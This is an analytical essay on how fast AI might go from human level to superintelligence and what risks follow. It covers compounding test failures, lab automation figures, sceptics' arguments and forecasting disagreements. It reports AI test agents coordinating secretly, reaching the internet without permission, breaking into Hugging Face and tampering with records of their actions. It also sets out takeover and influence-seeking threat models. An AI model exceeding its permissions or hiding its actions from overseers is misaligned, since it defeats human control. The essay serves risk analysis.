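Slightly worse testing of each generation of AI can make a serious fault in the final system much more likely. Suppose it takes ten generations to get from human level to superintelligence, and at each one there is a 5 percent chance that testers miss a serious fault that all later systems inherit. The chance that the final system has such a fault is about 40 percent. If longer testing reduced the chance of a miss to 1 percent per generation, the total would be just under 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody ever finds and removes an old fault.

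#### Fewer chances to learn from weaker systems

In a slow takeoff, people see moderately dangerous AI systems misbehave before anyone builds extremely dangerous ones. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

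According to 80,000 Hours, Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully, so everyone else got to learn from a fairly small disaster. But learning takes time. OpenAI gave a public account in July, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their investigation the month after, in August. If progress were ten times faster, a one-month delay would be equivalent to ten months at today's pace, and the investigators might be describing agents the company had already replaced.

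A fast takeoff could still be smooth, with every intermediate level of capability existing somewhere, if only for a week inside one company. Ord therefore goes too far when he writes that larger jumps between models would remove "any opportunity" to learn from intermediate ones. Engineers at that company might learn something from them, though legislators almost certainly wouldn't.

#### Progress that outsiders can't see

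*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that AI companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. If a company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, outsiders today would be unaware of three months of progress. If progress were ten times faster, the same delay would leave them unaware of what would take two and a half years at today's pace, and the public might never see the models developed in between.

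When Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the British and American government institutes that test AI models did so only before public release and had no way to track the systems that companies used internally. Outsiders have gained some access since. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it said could help competitors speed up their own research. Readers therefore have to take the main finding largely on trust. If a much larger acceleration began, the company would have an even stronger commercial reason to keep the details secret.

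### What could go wrong

Besides loss of control, Chan and colleagues fear that new threats would emerge faster than society could adapt, and that a few people or states could escape the checks on their power.

Their example of threats outrunning defences is a virus and a vaccine. AI might speed up the design of both equally, but a released virus copies itself and spreads on its own, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time.

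Suppose it takes a year to design a virus, a year to design a vaccine against it, and another year to vaccinate everyone. AI then cuts both design times to a week. Vaccination still takes a year, so people are protected from a single virus about a year after it appears, instead of two. But an attacker could now design about fifty more viruses during that year. The main problem in this example is the number of new threats that can arrive while people are still dealing with the first.

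Defenders might do better where everything is digital, because AI could find a security hole and write the repair just as fast. But people can still slow the defence down. Anthropic says that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that the hard part of cyber defence has already shifted from finding vulnerabilities to patching them in time. The order of inventions also matters. If models that can design a pathogen arrive a year before adequate safeguards against misuse, it won't help much that the safeguards were also developed at record speed.

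A human attacker could do all of this with an obedient AI, so none of it requires a misaligned one. Losing control of AI is a separate risk. Chan and colleagues expect people to lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems as they do less of the research themselves. Someone who hasn't written training code for two years would probably be bad at spotting a bug an AI planted in it. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

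A hard takeoff could weaken checks on power by turning a small lead into a large one. Suppose a country is four months ahead of its rival at today's pace. If it then advances ten times as fast for four months while the rival continues as before, its lead grows by what would take three years at today's pace. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one this way, especially in cyberspace, and that rivals who saw this coming might attack first. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* goes further and claims that superintelligence would probably provide a decisive military advantage.

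A hard takeoff could also make it easier to seize power within a country. Anyone who wants to do that today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, a would-be dictator would need far fewer willing people. Solving alignment wouldn't remove this danger and might make it worse, because a dictator would want an AI that reliably obeys its owner.

Spreading the technology more widely would reduce the leader's advantage, but it might also make control harder, because a close race leaves less time for testing. According to Patel, Christiano fears that China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. The American lab would then find it much harder to slow down, even if it could see its own models getting out of control.

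### How an estimate above 10 percent can arise

Hubinger hasn't published the reasoning behind his estimate of more than 10 percent. But the steps of the argument can produce a number like his without any of them being close to certain. No researcher has endorsed these particular values, which are only for illustration:

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps happen | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
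| AI research is automated within ten years | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| An intelligence explosion follows | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| People lose control of AI | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Everyone dies | 0.75 | 0.105 |

The result is 10.5 percent. Each number after the first is conditional, so the 0.4 is the chance that people lose control of AI if an intelligence explosion has already happened. This step covers both the alignment premise and the premise about slow institutions. For example, the 0.4 might combine a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligence is misaligned with an 80 percent chance that nobody stops it if it is.

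Some of the values can be compared with other estimates. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* reports that 53 percent of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50 percent likely. But the survey asked about technological progress in general becoming more than ten times faster within five years, so the comparison is only rough.

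Christiano's recent figures allow a rough estimate for loss of control. He sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down and, as Constantin reports, about a 10 percent chance of a takeover in the same period. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 0.3, a little below the 0.4 in the table. The estimate is crude because only the first figure explicitly assumes that nobody slows down. In the same interview he sounded more pessimistic, calling it "quite likely" that developers would lose control of their systems at some point during a rapid explosion (quoted by thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

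Halving any one of the four values halves the result, to about 5 percent. Someone who thinks an explosion is half as likely therefore reaches the same estimate as someone who thinks loss of control is half as likely, though for a different reason. Both estimates would be well below Hubinger's, but they would still mean about a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. A sceptic would have to halve the result four times to get it below 1 percent.

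The 0.75 in the last step is especially doubtful, because it is high for someone who shares Christiano's uncertainty about how many people would die. Reducing it to 0.25 lowers the chance of extinction to 3.5 percent but leaves the chance of losing control at 14 percent. Two people could therefore agree about everything up to the takeover and still give very different estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone.

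The table also leaves out every disaster that doesn't involve an intelligence explosion. Suppose that if AI research is automated but no explosion follows, there is a 10 percent chance of losing control and the same 75 percent chance that everyone then dies. That adds 2.6 percentage points, for a total of about 13 percent. Halving the chance of an explosion then reduces the total only to about 9 percent, because automating AI research without an explosion still carries a smaller risk. Evidence against a hard takeoff is therefore less reassuring than the table's multiplication suggests.

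### Why the danger would fall in a short period

A risk of 10.5 percent spread evenly over ten years is about 1.1 percent a year. Many familiar risks are roughly constant from year to year, such as a middle-aged driver's chance of dying in a crash.

A hard takeoff would instead concentrate the risk in the period after an intelligence explosion began. With the same illustrative numbers, the risk from it would be 30 percent once an explosion began (0.4 multiplied by 0.75) and almost zero in a year without one. A forecaster who didn't know which year it would begin might still give about 1 percent for each of the ten years, since that is the average, even though no single year would carry a 1 percent risk.

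We can't simply apply Christiano's 10 percent estimate for the coming year to every year of the decade, because people who got through an intelligence explosion with AI under control would face much less danger afterwards.

Because the risk is concentrated in the takeoff, years without an AI catastrophe aren't very reassuring. A patient who stays healthy for six months while waiting for a dangerous operation hasn't learned much about whether she will survive it. Similarly, five years without a catastrophe would be some evidence that a takeoff is further away than people feared, but almost no evidence about how it would go.

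Preparations have a deadline for the same reason. A security system finished a month before the takeoff could be as useful as one finished five years before, but one finished a year afterwards could be useless. Clymer and colleagues call the point at which AI agents become strong autonomous researchers "a natural deadline" for safety and governance measures. Nobody knows when it will come. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion now seems likely to happen in 2027, but reports that most people who worry about such risks think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. CSET warns that even good data on automation may not settle whether an explosion is coming.

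### Catastrophe without a hard takeoff, and the reverse

A slow takeoff could also end in disaster. Over twenty years, people might hand the running of companies, armies and power grids to AI systems one job at a time, and discover only at the end that the systems were pursuing goals other than the ones people intended. They would have had time to respond, but the problem might never have seemed urgent. Terrorists could also use AI to make a pathogen without any takeoff at all. Anthropic describes a future in which people still direct AI research and progress merely compounds, and worries that governments in that future might use AI to watch whole populations.

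A hard takeoff could also end well. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, where AI systems build their own successors, the models might be aligned and capable enough to solve the remaining safety problems themselves, or wise enough to halt development if they couldn't. Relying on this would be reckless, because it means trusting the systems before anyone can verify that they are trustworthy.

A superintelligence that tried to take over might not succeed quickly. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become superhuman in a few areas, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it became superhuman in general. They add that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments take time and new materials need supply chains. An AI that quickly designed a new weapon, for example, would still need people to build it.

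Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, expects the opposite. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that systems emerging from the feedback loop would be able to develop novel weapons "very quickly" and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Her view leaves much less time to respond than Chan's more cautious one. If a superintelligence could act on the world within weeks, people would have to be ready before the takeoff began. If it first needed years to build factories, people might have those years to find out what it was doing and stop it, even if the takeoff itself lasted only a few months.

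## The case that progress will be gradual

Some people who expect gradual change also expect it to be manageable, because society decides how quickly to adopt a new technology. Others expect AI to improve smoothly but still think it could end in catastrophe. People call both groups sceptics of a hard takeoff, but only the first would say Hubinger worries too much.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for manageable change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and predicts that it will transform the economy over decades. They argue that a long chain of events separates a new AI capability from its effects on the world, and that people can intervene at many points along it.

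Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review one another's work, illustrates the chain with law firms. A company trains a better language model (invention), someone builds a legal research tool with it (innovation), and law firms adopt the tool (diffusion). Each stage has its own delays. The tool might need a year of testing before it stops citing cases that don't exist. A firm's partners, clients and insurers might then take several more years to trust it, and a smarter model doesn't make insurers review new tools more often.

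Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Electricity took about forty years to make a large difference to productivity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. A more recent example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ChatGPT's early growth, often cited as evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast, came from curious early users. ChatGPT reached its first 100 million users in about two months, but they say the next 100 million took about a year. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion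 on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

These figures are old for this field, and the one about thinking models also supports the other side, because a single product update mostly removed a barrier that had looked like slow human adaptation. Hardly anyone used thinking models while people had to select them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches between models automatically.

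Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks much more capable AI could remove other barriers too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises his argument that such systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. Installing today's AI in a law firm is a bit like replacing the accounting software, whereas adding one of these systems would be more like hiring a lawyer, which firms already know how to do. This is a good reply where the obstacle is that AI is awkward to use, but a weaker one where it is regulation or legal liability, since even a brilliant new doctor needs a licence.

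A more serious problem for the normal-technology view is that the feedback loop lab researchers fear, in which AI speeds up AI research, hardly depends on adoption in the wider economy. An AI company is the first user of the research models it builds, so only the people who built a model need to adopt it for it to speed up their research. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside one company before most hospitals had adopted even the previous year's model.

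Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because some of the bottlenecks in building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so a better technical design can't remove them. Whether such bottlenecks would stop self-improvement depends largely on how heavily AI research relies on scarce compute.

They also say that risks arise from deploying AI, not from developing it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is hard to reconcile with this, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time and no customer was using them. If running a test counts as deployment, then deployment starts before there is a product for anyone to regulate, insure or refuse to buy, and many of the opportunities to intervene come too late.

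#### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about safety for a separate reason. They believe people can control AI without aligning it, for example by monitoring it and restricting what it can do, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Someone could accept their argument that adoption will be slow and still reject this one, as Hubinger and Christiano would.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the idea of superintelligence makes sense. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor consider it "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They don't think biology fixes the limits of human ability, because people become more capable as their tools, including AI, improve. They predict, for example, that AI won't forecast elections meaningfully better than trained teams of people using simple software.

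This comparison works only while the people in the team add something. Its proponents accept that in chess, where huge amounts of computation help, AI is now far better than people. If AI research is more like chess than election forecasting, a human with an AI assistant may eventually do no better than the assistant alone.

#### What they expect within ten years

*AI 2027* is a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his coauthors asked Narayanan and Kapoor what they thought that year would look like, and the two answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". They won't describe 2035 in any detail, because they think scenarios that far ahead are useful only to people who already expect superintelligence.

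Kokotajlo's own record partly supports their view. They call the technical predictions in his 2021 essay about the years to 2026 "eerily accurate", but say his predictions about society were mostly wrong, and he has conceded this. However, a hard takeoff would begin as a technical event inside a few companies, which is closer to what he predicted well.

In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". Their reassurance about the next ten years therefore depends a lot on their belief, as of September 2025, that AI was nowhere close to improving itself.

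### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, attacked Good's argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). Good treated intelligence as something a machine has by itself and can use to design a better machine. Chollet thinks intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. He doubts that a human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days. In his view, most of what makes a person capable is outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. He concludes that no single machine can set off an explosion, because civilisation as a whole produces better technology, and civilisation improves gradually.

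Chollet is right that a brilliant mind in isolation wouldn't achieve much, but an AI model at a frontier lab doesn't work in isolation. Its developers have trained it on a large part of what people have written, and it can run code and use the company's computers. For AI research, that is most of the environment a human researcher has. The brain matters too, since chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn algebra.

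Chollet's other argument comes from the history of science. Science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods for making more discoveries. The number of researchers has doubled roughly every 15 to 20 years, and their computers have become exponentially faster. Yet Chollet thinks science has progressed at about a constant rate. He attributes this to growing friction, because the remaining problems are harder, larger fields are more difficult to coordinate, and each generation has to study longer before it can contribute.

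Even if Chollet is right about the past, AI research could still become much faster. Suppose each doubling of the research workforce produces the same amount of progress. If the workforce doubles every 18 years, science advances by one step in that time. If a company could double its workforce of AI researchers every six months, it would advance by 36 steps in the same period. Progress would still be steady, as Chollet says, but 36 times as fast. The company couldn't keep doubling its workforce forever, so its total progress would depend on how many doublings it could manage before it ran short of compute or ideas.

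AI would also avoid some of the friction that slows human research. A company can copy a trained model in minutes, while raising and educating a new physicist takes more than twenty years. One frontier lab researcher told Field and colleagues that the "massive binding constraint" of human time will disappear once models can judge their own work well enough. The remaining problems could still be hard, and copies of one model might all get stuck on the same ones.

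Chollet's argument is about how fast progress will be once AI can do research, so it doesn't imply that human-level AI is far away. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to try to build it.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks the frontier labs are taking the wrong approach. He argues that language models lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and a real understanding of the physical world, and that making them larger won't fix this. In late 2025 he left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start a company, where he wants to build "world models", systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the results of their actions.

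LeCun expects human-level AI to arrive through years of gradual improvement, not through someone discovering its secret and switching on a machine. He expects engineers to make the systems safe as they build them, and usually compares this to the jet engine, which nobody could have made reliable before inventing it.

Lab researchers can again point out that earlier predictions of a stall were wrong. That is a reason to discount new ones, but it doesn't prove that the next barrier isn't real. A better reply is that an AI doesn't need to understand the physical world very well to improve AI. If it can write training code, run experiments and interpret the results, it could speed up the search for whatever language models are missing.

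LeCun's view could also count against gradualism. If one missing ingredient is holding AI back, finding it might produce a sudden jump, especially if companies already have huge data centres to run the new system. LeCun would probably answer that several ingredients are missing and that each will take years to get working.

His timeline is closer to the labs' than his criticism suggests. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", which could put it within the ten years that worry Hubinger. He disagrees with the labs mainly about how AI will reach that level and how dangerous it will be.

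### Gradualists inside the labs

Some researchers at the frontier labs also doubt that the change will be sudden. One lab researcher in the Field interviews rejected the "all or nothing view", in which self-improvement isn't happening now but somebody will one day get it working. The change seemed "much more gradual" to this researcher, who expected AI to add to the supply of research labour, with no sharp line between a tool that helps researchers and a system that replaces them.

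Another lab researcher suspected that AI might pass a threshold such as automated research and that passing it would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". The researcher also expected the labs to sell their best models instead of keeping them, because the labs know so little about other industries. If so, the rest of the economy would see and use powerful AI at about the same time as the labs.

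A third described a self-improving system as an "event horizon" beyond which it was impossible to see. These views can be reconciled, because AI could take over research one task at a time for years, with little drama, and progress could then speed up sharply when people stopped being the slowest part of the process. A professor in the study predicted that companies would then try "by all means" to remove the humans from the process.

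The researcher who expected gradual change did not think it would necessarily be safe. Asked what milestones to watch for, this participant named three: developers no longer understand at all how a model works, models stop reasoning in a form people can read, and AI does things it couldn't explain to us, just as an adult couldn't make a ten-year-old understand how a language model works. People could reach that last milestone slowly and still be unable to check what their systems were doing.

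### Christiano's argument for continuity

In his 2018 post on takeoff speeds, Christiano gave the best-known argument that progress will be smooth but dangerous. A slightly worse version of almost any technology is easier to make than the good version, and it is usually still useful. Because many people are trying to build powerful AI, someone will probably build the worse version first. So before there is an AI that could transform the world in a year, there should be one that is slower, more expensive or less reliable, and that transforms it over several years.

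The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is excellent at it, so progress will already have sped up somewhat by the time the excellent one arrives.

Christiano's best counterexample to gradual progress is the atomic bomb, which was far more powerful than any bomb before it. But that jump had special physical causes. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and an explosive chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so nobody could start with a tiny bomb and gradually improve it. The main question for AI is whether intelligence has anything like a critical mass.

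The usual argument for expecting a sudden jump in AI capabilities is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large, yet only humans have built cities. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it's unsurprising that they were bad at it and that our ancestors improved quickly once evolution began to favor such abilities. AI developers try to make every model useful, so they are less likely than evolution to miss a large, easy improvement.

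One frontier lab researcher told Field and colleagues that self-improvement has a "bootstrapping level", with key thresholds such as whether a model can evaluate its own answers, which the researcher said models couldn't do until recently. A model could cross such a threshold gradually, judging its answers correctly 60 percent of the time, then 75, then 90, even though the threshold sounds like a critical mass. Christiano's argument would then still hold, because self-improvement would work badly before it worked well.

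For the next ten years, the length of that period matters more than whether it exists. Christiano now expects superintelligence within about six months of full automation. This is compatible with his 2018 argument because AI systems that do mediocre research already exist. If METR is right about the speed-up at Anthropic, the smooth acceleration he predicted may already have begun.

The economic boom Christiano expected to accompany gradual AI progress hasn't happened. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2028 and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast by his test, even if every model had been only slightly better than the one before.

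### DeepMind's assumption

Google DeepMind relies on a similar idea in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how it plans to prevent severe harm from AI. The paper assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that gradual increases in inputs such as compute and research effort won't produce large jumps in general capability. It also assumes that AI won't stop at human level, that very powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that automated research could set off a feedback loop of accelerating progress.

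Progress can accelerate and still be continuous in the paper's sense, because the paper measures continuity against inputs rather than time. If AI systems add to the research effort, inputs can grow much faster, and capability can rise smoothly with them in very little time.

DeepMind needs continuity because it plans to learn from each generation of models. Its researchers can test a safety method on today's systems, see where it fails and improve it before the systems become much more capable. But continuity doesn't guarantee how much time they will have to do this. If they review their safeguards every time the inputs double, they get ten reviews over ten doublings. Those reviews would be spread over ten years if each doubling takes a year, but over less than five months if each takes two weeks.

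Smooth progress in general capability can also hide a sudden increase in a particular danger. Suppose a cyberattack requires an AI to complete twenty steps in a row without a mistake. A model that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time will complete the attack about 1 percent of the time. If it succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, it will complete about 12 percent of attacks, and at 99 percent it will complete about 82 percent. Someone who tested only whole attacks might report almost no danger until shortly before it became severe. DeepMind's approach would therefore work better if testers also measured the individual steps.

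### Losing control by small steps

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Christiano describes how people could lose control without a sudden jump. It's easier to train AI to pursue what we can measure than what we actually want. A police force might ask AI to reduce crime and measure its success by the number of reported crimes, which the AI could lower by discouraging people from reporting them. As AI runs more of the world, more institutions pursue targets like this, and people find it harder to notice or correct the difference between those targets and what they want.

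He also describes a worse possibility, in which training favours systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as good behaviour gets them more responsibility. Then a crisis, perhaps a war or a natural disaster, causes many of them to fail at once. By that time, people depend on them too much to turn them off.

If armies and hospitals take forty years to reorganise around AI, people are unlikely to lose control of them within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that people choose each step and can refuse the next one. But refusing puts an organisation at a disadvantage when its competitors don't. Adoption is also fastest in AI companies, where each decision to hand over another research task to AI could look sensible at the time.

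### Speed as the source of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The worried participants were experts suggested by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by the effective altruism community. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

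After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median worried participant gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic gave 0.12 percent. But when the organisers asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 40 percent and 30 percent.

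Much of the dispute therefore seems to have been about speed. The median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 88 percent for the worried group and 90 percent for the sceptics. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, or that many tasks would still require humans, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

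The two sets of probabilities don't show exactly how much of the gap came from speed, because the thousand-year question also covered more outcomes, including a halving of the population and a fall in average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. Some of the sceptics' 30 percent may be for harms they also thought possible this century but which didn't count as existential catastrophes. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

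Discussion did little to bring the worried group and the sceptics together. The worried group's median estimate had started at 25 percent and the sceptics' at 0.10 percent, and many participants who changed their estimates said the project's arguments weren't the reason. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but they said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. One of the most informative questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, learning the answer was expected to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants.

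The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, and the forecasts are more than three years old, so the medians don't represent current expert opinion. A low estimate also didn't always mean a lack of concern. One participant in the sceptical group wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance, since both were "too damn high".

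## Whether AI research will be automated within the decade

The argument for a dangerous hard takeoff starts from the premise that AI will do most or all AI research within ten years. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study wanted demonstrations more than theory, and the labs have begun to publish some that bear on this premise. But most of the figures are companies' accounts of their own work, and they cover very different activities, from typing code to deciding what to study.

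### What the labs report

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Claude's share of the code can be larger than its share of the work. If an engineer spends a morning finding out why a training run keeps crashing and then asks Claude for a forty-line fix, Claude has written all of the code, but the engineer did the hard part. Anthropic's typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

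A more informative measure is how much work AI runs from start to finish. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes the work with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and a model may overstate how much of a project another copy of itself led. A constant bias would inflate the 26 percent but wouldn't explain the rise from 1 percent. However, the rise may partly reflect staff learning to give Claude the kinds of task it can lead.

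On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

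The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October, agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight. An intern who failed two out of three day-long assignments might still complete a few longer ones, but would be too unreliable to work unsupervised for a week. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

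Some successes also depend on human help. Help Net Security reported in September that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

Still, the unaided success rates were far lower in March, at 23 percent for the shorter tasks and 13 percent for the longer ones. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If they stop giving agents tasks that agents do badly, the success rate rises even if the model stays the same. But the researchers do find the agents useful. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024.

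METR's visit to Anthropic provides a partial outside check. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant, though METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that, according to METR, AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

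METR thought automation had gone further than Anthropic acknowledged. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from assessing this properly, and METR cautions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

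### Extending the time-horizon trend

The best-known public evidence is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish or fail a two-hour task in five minutes.

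METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, about the longest that METR's tasks could measure. METR warned in May that any value above 16 hours was unreliable, so claims about longer horizons are extrapolations.

A research project of six working months takes about 1,000 hours, and six doublings would take the horizon from 16 hours to 1,024. The horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months recently. Counting from March 2026, it would reach six months of work in March 2028 at the faster pace or September 2029 at the slower one. Chan and colleagues cite "tentative extrapolations" that give mid-2028 for research projects lasting months. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* is vaguer, saying that agents may match human researchers on such projects "in under a decade" if trends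 hold.

The date would fall outside the next ten years only if the horizon took more than twenty months to double on average, about five times as long as it does now. So small errors in the trend don't matter much.

Errors in the starting point don't matter much either. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. If the 16 hours were too long by that factor, the horizon would need slightly more than one extra doubling, or about five months at the faster pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains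 untested.

Some of the past growth was also easier than it looks on METR's chart. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model that could do the short ones could therefore do most of the others, so its time horizon would rise sharply without much improvement in the model. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases.

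Anthropic's models fit this pattern. The length of the tasks they could complete rose from four minutes to an hour and a half in the first year, doubling every 2.7 months, and then to twelve hours in the second, doubling every four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but this period includes the easier early gains, so four months is probably a better guide to the next few years.

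It's less clear how long the horizon has to become. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they didn't know what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. Kokotajlo had required an 80 percent horizon of three years, but in April he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

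### Why half of a benchmark is not a finished project

If a company's agents had a 50 percent horizon of 1,000 hours, half of its six-month projects would still fail. This hardly matters in some kinds of work. For example, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. If half the attempts at such a task failed, a company could run ten and keep the fastest version that passed.

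Suppose the company instead wants to know whether a new training method will still work in a model a hundred times larger. Ten agents might write ten reports with different answers, and someone would have to decide which to believe. Training the large model would settle the question, but at enormous cost. METR's original tasks mostly don't have this problem, because METR needs a clear way to tell success from failure.

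METR also timed generally skilled programmers rather than a lab's own specialists, who might be up to ten times faster in their own field. A task that METR counts as 16 hours could therefore take one of those specialists less than two.

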